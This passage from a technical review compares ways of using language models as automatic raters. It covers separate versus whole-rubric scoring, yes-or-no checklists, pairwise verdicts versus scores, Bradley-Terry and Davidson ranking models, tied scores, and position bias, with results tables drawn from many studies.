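A team that wants a usable profile still has to reduce the leftover correlation between dimensions, and asking about each dimension in a separate call helps. In Sunkavalli's test on six cheaper models, separate calls lowered the median leftover correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, with reductions in five of the six.

Separate calls can also bring the scores closer to people's. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested this on InfoBench, where raters answer yes-or-no questions about whether a response followed its instructions. GPT-4o's Kendall's tau with the human answers was 0.167 when it answered all the questions in one call and 0.464 when it answered each in a separate call. In the single call, the model leaned heavily towards "yes".

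The effect was less consistent for essays. With Llama-3.1-70B, separate calls agreed significantly better with people on 11 of 13 criteria. With GPT-4o, separate calls were significantly better on six and a single call on four. For two of the three essay prompts, a single call slightly helped GPT-4o with the criteria at the top of the list and hurt it on those lower down. Both models are old, so a team should compare the two methods on its own rater before paying for the extra calls.

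### Criteria that models read in their own way

Separate calls can't help if the model misunderstands the criterion. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* They altered texts in 18 ways, each aimed at a particular aspect of quality, and found from the models' scores that the models confused one criterion with another.

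Writing a longer definition may not fix this. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) gave models increasingly detailed instructions for 34 criteria from eight datasets. GPT-4-Turbo's average correlation with people was 0.414 when the prompt mentioned only quality and 0.468 when it named the criterion. Adding a full definition and a description of every grade raised it only to 0.469. A small model, Llama 3 8B, gained more from the full rubric (0.294 to 0.352), while Phi-3 got worse. The rubric apparently did little to change how GPT-4-Turbo already interpreted criteria such as coherence.

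Current models may have such ideas in common. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. On all seven datasets with graded criteria, the four agreed more with one another than with the human labels. On HelpSteer2, a successor to the HelpSteer data, their average weighted kappa was 0.66 with one another and 0.31 with the human labels. The gap was smallest on a set of dialogue replies, where the two averages were 0.61 and 0.50. The pattern held whether the models judged one criterion at a time or read the whole rubric at once.

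Some of this gap could come from noise in the human labels or from differences in instructions, because the models read rewritten rubrics while people had followed each benchmark's original ones. But the cause makes little difference to a team that wants its rater to reproduce human scores. On HelpSteer2, a program that ignored the responses and always gave the same scores matched people 60% of the time, while the three language models matched them between 39% and 55% of the time.

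### One whole rubric or separate criteria

Given these problems, a team might do better to show the rater the whole rubric and ask for one score. Dev and colleagues compared this approach with four methods that were more elaborate. They used five models from before the current generation and four sets of expert scores, which covered school essays, chatbot replies to harmful requests, answers to specialised biology questions, and the DNA-ordering logs.

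The simplest method gave the model the experts' rubric and asked for a score in one call. A second method, for the essays and chatbot replies, split the rubric into criteria and sub-criteria and combined their scores with weights. For the other two tasks, the rater instead went through a list of items, answered yes or no to each and added up the answers. The remaining methods had a model rewrite the rubric or a program tune the prompt, and neither helped reliably. The table gives the average distance from the expert score as a share of the scale, so lower is better:

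| Task and method | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, whole rubric | 0.134 | 0.119 | 0.128 | 0.129 | 0.136 |
| Essays, separate criteria | 0.136 | 0.155 | 0.142 | 0.167 | 0.180 |
| Harmful requests, whole rubric | 0.098 | 0.105 | 0.114 | 0.146 | 0.133 |
| Harmful requests, separate criteria | 0.235 | 0.196 | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.387 |
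| Biology, whole rubric | 0.120 | 0.131 | 0.152 | 0.175 | 0.263 |
| Biology, yes-or-no list | 0.144 | 0.146 | 0.136 | 0.148 | 0.155 |
| DNA orders, whole rubric | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.105 | 0.060 |
| DNA orders, yes-or-no list | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.086 | 0.131 | 0.081 |

The whole rubric beat separate criteria in all ten comparisons, though for GPT-4.1 on essays the two were practically equal. Dev and colleagues recommend it as the default. (Their headline figure, an error 9 to 25 percentage points lower, compares the whole rubric with weaker rater models and not with the other methods.)

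This is weaker evidence against separate criteria than it seems, because the method changed three things at once. It scored the criteria separately, used model-written criteria, and used weights fitted to 85 synthetic examples. Dev and colleagues suspect that the weights overfit the synthetic examples. Criteria written by the experts, with weights fitted to real human scores, might have done better.

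The yes-or-no list helped the three smaller models on the biology questions, though with only 48 answers the gain is convincing only for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It made all five models worse on the DNA orders. The most likely explanation is that the experts scored the two tasks differently. For each biology question they had a list of between 1 and 22 things to look for, so adding up items imitates what they did. For the DNA orders, they rated each attempt's success from 0 to 6.

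### Many simple questions

Researchers at Google had better results with yes-or-no questions. In *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models*, Metwally and McDuff (2025) report replacing Likert scales, which are graded scales with about five points, with a larger number of precise yes-or-no questions about answers to health queries. Agreement between raters, measured by the ICC, rose significantly. The full list took people too long, so a model selected the questions relevant to each answer. Raters then needed about half as long as with the Likert scales, and the gain in agreement remained.

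The yes-or-no questions were also better at detecting poor answers. The team took the records of 141 people with conditions such as diabetes and had a model answer health queries twice, once with the full record and once without the key measurements. An automatic rater using yes-or-no questions consistently gave lower scores to the answers written without the measurements. With Likert scales, the difference was smaller and inconsistent.

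The Google and RAND results conflict less than they appear to, because the two studies added different kinds of detail. Google's questions, such as whether an answer mentions the patient's blood glucose, left little to interpret. RAND's separate criteria were meant for subjective tasks, and each still required a judgement of degree, so splitting one vague question into several gave the rater more chances to make a mistake.

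The two teams also measured success differently. Google's main result is that raters who answer the same simple questions agree with one another. RAND measured the distance from an expert's score, which for essays was an overall impression. Raters can agree on every simple question and still produce a total that differs from people's overall judgement.

Overall scores and yes-or-no questions can rank responses differently even when people do all the rating. In the InfoBench data, the same three experts gave each response an overall score and answered the yes-or-no questions about it. Huynh and colleagues ranked the responses by overall score and by the share of "yes" answers, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings was only about 0.53. The share of "yes" answers gives a missed comma the same weight as a missed main point, while the experts presumably weighted them differently in their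 overall scores.

GPT-4o also agreed more closely with people when it gave one overall score (0.536) than when it answered separate yes-or-no questions (0.464). This comparison slightly disadvantages the yes-or-no method, because people's answers contain many ties and the model's, which were weighted by probability, contain few. The version of tau that Huynh and colleagues used can't reach 1 in that case.

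Asking more questions doesn't remove a rater's systematic errors either. Suppose a rater answers each question correctly 90% of the time, whether the right answer is yes or no. A response that meets 90% of the criteria will score 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% on average, however many questions there are, while one that meets half of them will still average 50%. If the pass mark is 85%, the first response will usually fail. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* recommends reporting how often the rater wrongly says yes and how often it wrongly says no for each question. These error rates also show which questions need rewriting.

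### Agreement on the parts and on the whole

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether raters agree more on particular qualities than on overall quality. The team gave 21 models 50,013 pairs of responses and asked which response was better overall. They also asked which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, humour or factual accuracy, using a separate call for each attribute in each order of the responses, which came to 182.7 million calls.

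In one comparison of two home-workout plans, 8 of 19 models preferred plan A and 11 preferred plan B. Yet all 19 rated B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer rated A more insightful. The models agreed on how the plans differed but gave those differences different weight in their overall judgements.

Across the whole collection, two models agreed on 90.7% of attributes and only 77.1% of overall preferences. But the first figure covers only comparisons in which both models gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the responses changed places, which was about 30% of them. The overall preferences went through no such filter, because the models gave them in one order only. When Cao and colleagues used a single reading for both, the advantage vanished:

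| Readings used | Agreement on overall preference | Agreement on all 87 attributes | Agreement on the 20 steadiest attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable in both orders | 77.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| First reading only | 76.7% | 76.5% | 81.0% |

If "no clear difference" counts as a separate answer, models agree less on attributes than on overall preferences, with a kappa of 0.43 against 0.49. So breaking a judgement into parts did not by itself make the models agree more, but choosing attributes that they can judge consistently raised agreement by about four points on a single reading.

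The attributes that are easiest to agree on are often the least important. When two models preferred different responses, they still agreed 96% of the time on which was more verbose, even after filtering, but only 64% of the time on which was more accurate. All these figures measure agreement between models. Seven people showed a similar pattern, with 92.3% agreement on attributes and 62.1% overall, but they judged just 23 pairs, which the team had picked mostly because models disagreed about them.

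The attributes are more useful when they are weighted. For each of 17 datasets, Cao and colleagues learned a weight for every attribute from three quarters of the reference labels, most of which were human preferences. On the remaining pairs, the weighted attributes matched the labels 72.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.5% for the models' own overall verdicts, and all 21 models improved. For four models studied more closely, the six most heavily weighted attributes accounted for 70% to 87% of the gain, so a team would not need to ask about all 87 attributes.

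The weights have to come from the team's own kind of data, because the same preference can match the labels in one dataset and not in another. Picking the more verbose response matched them 79% of the time in one dataset and 27% in another. Learning the weights also takes a fair number of labels. With 32 labelled pairs per dataset, two of the four models did slightly worse than with their own overall verdicts. With 256, all four did better, by between 1.7 and 4.1 points. A team with only a few dozen human labels is probably safer asking for one overall judgement and using the separate scores only to find out what went wrong.

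## Why win, loss or tie judgements can be more reliable

Some raters are stricter than others, so one person can give a response a 3 and another can give it a 4, even when they agree about which of two responses is better. The usual argument for preferring pairwise judgements to scores is that they record which response is better without being affected by these differences in strictness. This argument works for a panel of people but applies less well to a single automatic rater, which is usually equally strict with both responses.

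### How strictness cancels out

Suppose a score is the sum of three parts:

score = quality + severity + noise

Severity is how far a rater's scores tend to be above or below other raters', and noise is everything that changes from one judgement to the next. Suppose response A is 0.5 points better than response B. Suppose also that severity and noise are both normally distributed, and that severity has a standard deviation of 0.8 points across raters and noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

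If one person scores A and another scores B, the difference between their scores includes both people's severities and the noise in both scores. Its variance is 2 × 0.8² + 2 × 0.6² = 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. A gets the higher score with probability Φ(0.5 / 1.41) = 64%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the same person scores both, that person's severity cancels out. The variance falls to 2 × 0.6² = 0.72, and the probability that A gets the higher score rises to Φ(0.5 / 0.85) = 72%.

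The psychologist Louis Thurstone published a general version of this in 1927 as the law of comparative judgement. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, cites it as an early source of the win probabilities that researchers now use to compare language models. In Thurstone's model, each thing makes an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and people prefer whichever made the stronger impression. If the impressions have means *μ*ₐ and *μ*ᵦ, standard deviations *σ*ₐ and *σ*ᵦ, and a correlation of *ρ*, then

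P(A preferred) = Φ((*μ*ₐ − *μ*ᵦ) / √(*σ*ₐ² + *σ*ᵦ² − 2*ρσ*ₐ*σ*ᵦ))

In the example, both standard deviations are 1. *ρ* is 0 with two raters and 0.64 with one, because severity accounts for 64% of the variance. The formula then gives the same two probabilities as before. Anything that raises or lowers both impressions together makes the comparison more accurate.

The 72% comes from the difference between one person's scores for the two responses, so a team that wants scores from its human raters can get the same benefit without asking for win, loss or tie judgements, by giving both responses to the same person.

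### What a single model can gain

An automatic rater already judges both responses, so any leniency it shows equally to A and B cancels out when the team subtracts one score from the other. If its scores and verdicts were equally noisy, both would be right 72% of the time. If verdicts do better, something other than leniency must be the reason.

One possible reason is rounding. If the scale allows only whole numbers, a model that would score two responses 7.6 and 7.9 has to give both an 8. In the example above, suppose the unrounded scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between two whole numbers. After rounding, A is ahead 50% of the time, the two tie 37% of the time, and B is ahead 13% of the time. Breaking the ties with a coin toss puts A ahead 68% of the time, so rounding lowers accuracy by about four points. The loss is larger if the model mostly uses a few of the numbers.

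Another possible reason is that a model detects more when it reads both responses together. If A includes a step that B leaves out, a rater that sees only B may not detect the omission. Focusing on the differences would reduce the noise. If the standard deviation of the noise fell from 0.6 to 0.4, the rater would be right 81% of the time.

### Evidence from human raters

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested comparisons and scores on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In a variety of tasks, comparisons had less noise per judgement than scores and were typically faster to collect. But each comparison also contained less information, because it doesn't show the size of the difference.

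The lost information matters once a team combines several judgements. Suppose five people each score both responses, with the noise from the example. The average of their five differences favours A 91% of the time. If the same five people give only verdicts, with the same noise, the majority favours A 86% of the time. Comparing the responses directly would have to reduce the noise from 0.6 to about 0.5 for the majority to favour A as often as the average does.

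*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) derives a general rule of this kind. Comparisons have the smaller worst-case error if their noise variance, multiplied by a certain factor, is below the noise variance of scores. Scores become better at a second, lower factor, and the theory doesn't settle which is better between the two. With enough judgements, the rule doesn't depend on the number of items or judgements. When Shah and colleagues fitted their models to the Mechanical Turk data, comparisons gave smaller errors in the tasks where the comparisons' noise was low enough, as the theory predicted. The human evidence therefore doesn't favour comparisons for every task.

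The two forms can also disagree. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reanalysed six Mechanical Turk experiments in which some people compared items directly and others scored them. It converted the scores into verdicts and tested whether the two sets differed. The evidence of a difference was stronger for the more subjective tasks, which involved ages in photographs, search results and advertising taglines. However, the experiments ranged from 388 to 1,000 responses, and a larger experiment gives stronger evidence for a difference of the same size. The test also can't show which set was closer to the truth.

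*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which comparing texts gave more robust rankings than rating them directly. In one, by Carlson and Montgomery (2017), crowdworkers compared political adverts by how negative they were and survey answers by how much fear of immigration they expressed. The resulting rankings were more reliable than experts' direct ratings. But the two methods mostly agreed, with rank correlations of 0.85 for the adverts and 0.77 for the survey answers, so a team that already has careful expert scores would gain little by replacing them.

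*PEAR* (2026), a paper on automatic measures of translation quality, cites recent work in which annotators marked errors more consistently when they saw two translations side by side. They still marked errors in detail for each translation, which suggests that the benefit comes from seeing both. A team can show raters two outputs together and still collect scores.

Best-worst scaling gets more information from each comparison. The rater sees a small set of items, often four, and picks the best and the worst. With four items, these two choices settle five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. Like pairwise judgement, it avoids a numerical scale, but the rater has to keep four texts in mind, which is harder with long responses.

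### From verdicts to a ranking

Verdicts on separate pairs don't directly rank a larger set of systems. The usual solution is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, which gives each system *i* a strength *z*ᵢ such that

P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*ᵢ) + exp(*z*ⱼ))

The difference between two strengths is therefore the logarithm of the odds. If A beats B three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and A's strength is 1.10 higher. If B beats C two times out of three, the odds are 2 to 1 and B's strength is 0.69 higher. The model predicts that A will beat C with odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. If someone compares them and A wins only 80% of the time, no set of strengths fits every result exactly, so a program looks for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely.

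Only the differences between strengths are meaningful, because adding 1 to every strength changes no prediction. A system can therefore rank first even when every system is bad. Sood accepts this limit and recommends win rates for comparing models, but not for setting safety thresholds or weighing costs against benefits, which need an absolute scale.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same kind of curve but change after every comparison. In the version Huang and Zhou use, a 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of winning. The winner gains 32 points multiplied by its predicted probability of not winning, so a win between equals earns 16 points and an expected win earns fewer. The final ratings depend on the order of the comparisons, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit avoids this problem by using them all at once.

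The original Bradley-Terry model has no ties. Counting a tie as half a win for each side is a common workaround, but it treats ten ties like five wins and five losses. In 1970 Roger Davidson added a parameter *ν* for how readily the rater declares a tie. Writing *π* for exp(*z*),

P(*i* wins) = *π*ᵢ / (*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ + *ν*√(*π*ᵢ*π*ⱼ))

P(tie) = *ν*√(*π*ᵢ*π*ⱼ) / (*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ + *ν*√(*π*ᵢ*π*ⱼ))

The model estimates *ν* from the data along with the strengths. With *ν* = 1 it predicts the following:

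| Strengths (*π*) | First wins | Tie | Second wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 4 and 1 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 16 and 1 | 76% | 19% | 5% |

Ties are most common between systems of equal strength, so a tie is evidence that two systems are close in strength. The odds of a win against a loss are the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, for example 4 to 1 in the second row.

### GPT-5 and its tied scores

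Landesberg, who reported the correlations of 0.47 overall and 0.27 within prompts given earlier, ran the most detailed test of the rounding explanation. GPT-5 scored, on a scale from 0 to 100, four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Two came from the same Llama model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model.

Given a scale with 101 possible scores, GPT-5 used only about 20 of them. Two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time, and for 99% of prompts at least two responses shared the top score. Picking the top-scoring response, with ties broken at random, gave only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have given.

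Landesberg then gave GPT-5 7,000 pairs and asked which response was better:

| | From scores | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy on pairs without a tie | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Accuracy with each tie counted as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Share of the possible improvement | 21.1% | 61.2% |

By a rough calculation, about four fifths of the 20-point gain in the third row came from pairs that the scores had left tied, and the rest came from pairs that the scores had put in the wrong order. Of the tied pairs, 3,662 had a winner in the reference labels. GPT-5 chose a winner in 97.9% of these, with an accuracy of 78.5%. On the pairs that the scores had separated, its pairwise accuracy works out at roughly 85%, compared with 75.2% for the scores.

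There are so many ties mainly because the model gives most responses the same few scores. Sood found an extreme case in a public sample of similar data, where GPT-4.1-nano had given 61% of responses a score of exactly 0.85 out of 1. Having only 20 score levels matters less. In Landesberg's simulations, reducing a continuous score to 20 evenly used levels lowered the share of the possible improvement only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while five levels lowered it to 40.8%. The prompts also differed. The pairwise prompt told GPT-5 to declare a tie only if the responses were truly indistinguishable, while the scoring prompt didn't ask it to separate them.

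There are good reasons to doubt the size of the gain. The reference labels were scores released with the dataset, and Landesberg collected no new human votes. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, describe the same prompts and kinds of response, with GPT-5 providing the reference scores. If those are the released labels, as seems likely, the experiment measured how well GPT-5 agrees with itself. Easy pairs also inflate the results. Accuracy was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. In 500 of the 7,000 pairs, one response came from a model instructed to be unhelpful, and Landesberg warns that these 500 pairs inflate the share of the possible improvement.

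The advantage was also less general when the task was to choose the best of four responses. Landesberg first combined the available verdicts for 3,741 prompts, and the share of the possible improvement rose from 20.7% to 51.3%. Almost none of those prompts had verdicts on all six pairs, though. In a stricter test, the raters compared every pair:

| Rater | Prompts | Share of improvement from scores | Share from all six comparisons |
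|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Scoring did better with both raters and used less than half as much text. But these samples are small, and GPT-5's scores did far better here than on the 5,000 prompts, a difference the paper doesn't explain. The result is a reason not to extrapolate from two responses to four, but it doesn't settle which method is better.

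Raters also differ a lot in how often their scores tie, and those with fewer ties have less to gain from win, loss or tie judgements. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2's scores tied on 25% of pairs, while four other models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, had ties on 55% to 61%. GPT-5.2 also had the highest correlation within prompts, at 0.70, although it may have had an advantage if an earlier GPT-5 model wrote the labels.

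### Other ways to get finer scores

If coarse scores are the problem, a team could make them finer and keep the scale. Licht and colleagues tried this with five open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They used the adverts, the survey answers and speeches from US congressional hearings that crowdworkers had compared by how much the speaker was grandstanding.

When the models scored each text from 1 to 9, the scores bunched. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the adverts a 1 or an 8. But before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score, and Licht and colleagues averaged the scores, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose a model gives one text a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7, and another text a 90% chance of an 8 and a 10% chance of a 7. It will usually write 8 for both, but the averages are 7.6 and 7.9.

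Plain scores did worse than comparisons, but the probability-weighted scores matched or beat them. These are the rank correlations with the human ranking for Qwen 2.5 72B, after it had seen five examples:

| Texts | Comparisons | Probability-weighted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Negative adverts | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Grandstanding | 0.56 | 0.66 |

The human rankings came from pairwise comparisons, which should if anything have favoured the pairwise method. Scoring also needed far fewer calls, with one per text, while each text appeared in around 20 to 40 comparisons.

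Weighting can't help much if the model puts nearly all its probability on one number. Llama 3.3 70B did this, so its weighted scores for the adverts still bunched around a few values. Many commercial models also provide few or none of these probabilities. With GPT-4o, typically more than 90% of texts had at least one of the nine scores missing from the 20 most likely outputs.

Averaging repeated scores doesn't require access to probabilities, but it may break ties only at random. Landesberg averaged five scores per response on 500 prompts. The share of prompts with a tied top score fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

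Ties also matter less when the aim is to rank systems. GPT-4.1-nano's scores were often exactly 0.85 in Sood's sample, but in Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark its uncorrected average scores put 90.9% of pairs of systems in the same order as the reference scores did. Four of the ten pairs were easy because they included the deliberately unhelpful system, but the other six were not. Over hundreds of prompts, the minority of responses with different scores can be enough to rank the systems.

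And some ties are correct. When Sood compared GPT-4.1-nano's scores for pairs of responses to the same prompt, the scores tied in 12 of 14 pairs where both responses came from the same model with the same instructions, but in only 2 of 20 where one response was deliberately unhelpful. Forcing a winner in the first group would mostly add noise.

### A benchmark with scores near the top

Scores also bunched together in a July 2026 test of newer models. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models incomplete evidence from 988 cases, such as server logs from an outage, and asked them to propose hypotheses worth investigating. An automatic rater, Seed 2.0 Pro, scored the answers from 1 to 5 on up to six dimensions. It also compared the answers in pairs, judging each pair in both orders, and Davidson's model converted the verdicts into ratings.

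In the three scientific subjects, between 95% and 98% of the scores were 4 or higher. Within each subject, the models' average scores were less than one point apart. The pairwise results appeared to separate the models much more clearly. The strongest models won about 71% of their comparisons, and the weakest won 9%.

Zhong and colleagues' figure for how much more compressed the scores are than the pairwise ratings, 430 to 725 times, has no useful meaning because it divides rating points by points on a 5-point scale. Multiplying all the ratings by ten would make it ten times larger. Averages in a narrow range can still distinguish models, since with hundreds of cases a difference of 0.1 between two averages can be well beyond chance. A fair comparison would count how many pairs of models each method separates with statistical confidence.

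The two methods ranked the models differently, with a Kendall's tau between 0.52 and 0.82 depending on the subject. There is evidence that the pairwise ranking was right. Experts judged 1,500 of the pairs, and the ranking from their verdicts had a tau of 0.90 with the automatic pairwise ranking, though only 0.53 in biomedical science. Zhong and colleagues report no such check for the scores, so the results can't show that comparing pairs agreed better with experts than scoring did.

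### Accept or reject decisions

Huang and Zhou's study of conference papers shows how a difference in placement on the scale can look like a difference in judgement. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, read the abstracts of the 232 ICLR papers in the evenly spread sample described earlier. It scored each paper from 1 to 10 and separately compared papers in pairs, about ten comparisons per paper. Huang and Zhou used Elo ratings to turn the verdicts into a ranking, then rescaled the ratings so that the lowest became 1 and the highest 10.

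The two methods ordered the papers about equally well. Rank correlations with the reviewers' average scores were 0.422 for direct scoring and 0.410 for comparing, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.127 to 0.151. But when Huang and Zhou accepted every paper with a score of at least 6, comparing seemed far better. Direct scores were 2.1 points too high on average, and 97% of them were between 6 and 8, so direct scoring accepted nearly every paper.

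Huang and Zhou then repeated the test on all 11,513 papers with scores, and gave each method its own cut-off. They chose the cut-offs so that each method rejected 59.5% of papers, the share that reviewers had scored below 6:

| | Scoring | Comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Weak papers rejected, cut-off of 6, 232 papers | 4.3% | 66.4% |
| Kappa with reviewers, cut-off of 6, 232 papers | 0.034 | 0.267 |
| Kappa with reviewers, cut-off of 6, all papers | 0.004 | 0.076 |
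| Kappa with reviewers, matched cut-offs, all papers | 0.112 | 0.079 |

When the cut-offs were matched, comparing no longer had an advantage, and scoring was slightly but significantly better. Moving a cut-off doesn't change the order of the papers, so the earlier advantage came entirely from where the scores fell on the scale. Part of that advantage came from the stretching rather than the comparisons. A team can make the same adjustment if it knows roughly what share of items people would reject, which it can estimate from a random calibration set.

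Scoring did even better with the same number of calls. Ten comparisons per paper take five calls per paper, because each call covers two papers. When Huang and Zhou instead scored each paper five times and averaged the results, the correlation with reviewers rose from 0.396 to 0.482. Landesberg saw much less benefit from averaging, so a team can't count on a gain this large. Huang and Zhou also point out that a Bradley-Terry fit would probably have made better use of the comparisons than Elo did.

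Neither method was accurate enough to use alone. On the full set of papers, no method was more accurate than rejecting every paper. The best method also changed when Huang and Zhou switched to two other models, so the results are evidence against the claim that comparing is generally better, but weak evidence that scoring is.

### Whether comparing improves the ordering

The cleanest test of direct attention would use the same model and unrounded scores, and vary only whether the model sees one response or two. *PEAR* comes close. It trained small models to judge translations without a reference. Some scored one translation at a time, and others read two together and predicted the difference in quality. Both kinds started from the same underlying model, learned from the same human ratings and gave continuous outputs, so rounding can't explain the result.

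Giving the models both translations helped a little. The average of two measures of agreement with people, soft pairwise accuracy and tie-calibrated accuracy, rose from 68.6 to 69.4 for the smaller model and from 69.0 to 69.8 for the larger one. Some of this gain may come from the training target rather than from seeing both translations, because the pairwise models were trained on differences between human scores, which cancel some of the raters' severity. A large, prompted general-purpose model could gain more or less than these specialised ones.

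In another test, Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini score papers in groups of five, so that it could see the others while scoring each one. The correlation with reviewers was 0.388, no better than the 0.422 for papers scored alone. Seeing the alternatives evidently does not improve the ordering by itself, at least for a weak model and papers on different subjects.

By contrast, in Landesberg's data, comparisons were about 85% accurate and scores 75% on pairs that the scores had already separated. That would be a large improvement in ordering if people had supplied the labels. The best-supported advantage of verdicts is finer resolution, because they make a model choose between responses to which it would otherwise give the same score. Verdicts also have an advantage in placement at a fixed cut-off, but it disappears once the team adjusts the cut-off. Any improvement in ordering beyond these two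 effects looks small in the controlled translation test and absent in the conference papers.

A team can use its own calibration set to check whether win, loss or tie judgements would help. It should first count how often two responses to the same prompt receive the same score. It should then score each response several times, using as many calls as the comparisons would need, and average the scores. If the comparisons still match human raters more often than the averaged scores do, on the same pairs and with ties counted as half right, they are worth running. If the averaged scores do as well, the team can keep the scale, which also shows how good each response is.

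## How win, loss or tie judgements go wrong

Win, loss or tie judgements can separate two responses that would get the same score on a graded scale. But when the responses are about equally good, the verdict may depend on the order they appear in, on a confident tone or on chance. A team can test for each of these faults before it relies on the verdicts.

### Position bias

To test for position bias, a team has the rater judge each pair twice, swapping the responses the second time. The two verdicts can combine in four ways:

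| Verdicts in the two orders | Result |
|---|---|
| The same response wins both times | Consistent winner |
| The same position wins both times | Reversal |
| A tie in one order, a winner in the other | Partial conflict |
| A tie both times | Consistent tie |

The rater has a position bias if most reversals favour the same position, but if they split about evenly between the two, it probably just can't reliably separate the two answers.

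When responses are close in quality, swapping their order can very often reverse the verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models compare summaries of similar length for 200 news articles. With no tie option, between 24% and 53% of verdicts reversed, depending on the model and the layout of the prompt. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second for 1%. When the article came last, it picked the first in both orders for 7% and the second for 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of model and layout, the models favoured the summary next to the article.

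Many newer models have much less position bias. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the order of the responses in 439 pairs. For five language models from 2026, swapping changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than asking again did. For two older models, it changed 37 and 21 more. But some recent models are still strongly biased. In a test from *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever response came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first once. Among the 21 raters that Norman and colleagues tested, the bias ranged from 0.2 to 19.2 percentage points from an even split.

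Even a modest bias toward the first response can distort a ranking if one system's responses always come first. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its responses came first. That is more than the median improvement claimed in the 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected.

Telling the rater to ignore the order isn't enough to remove position bias. Lukassen and colleagues included this instruction in every prompt, but all eight typed decision models they tested (classifiers that return probabilities, such as Jev) still had the bias.

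The way a team reads the verdict can also make position bias look worse than it is. Some teams save time by taking the verdict the model is most likely to start its output with, without having it write anything. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three Qwen3 models would have started with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. On those pairs, the shortcut returned whichever response came first. The shortcut shifted the measured position bias by 42 points but, in most conditions, changed accuracy by less than one point.

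### Combining verdicts that conflict

The usual rule is to keep a verdict if it stays the same when the two responses are swapped, and to call the pair a tie if it changes. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends either calling a tie or sending the pair to a person when the verdict changes.

Suppose a rater judges 100 pairs, each with a clearly better response, in both orders. It is right both times on 70 pairs, wrong both times on 10, and reverses its choice on 20. On each reversed pair, as *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out, one verdict is right and the other wrong, so the rater's accuracy in a single order averages 80%. If the team calls the 20 reversals ties, accuracy falls to 70%, because none of those ties is correct. If it counts each reversal as half right, accuracy is still 80%. Judging both orders stops a system from gaining through its position and identifies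 the least certain verdicts, but it doesn't in itself produce more correct ones.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested the tie rule on two benchmarks. MT-Bench includes pairs that people called ties. In LLMBar, one response follows the instruction and the other only looks good, so a tie is always wrong. The table shows agreement with the human labels:

| Rater | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, tie rule | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, tie rule |
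|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

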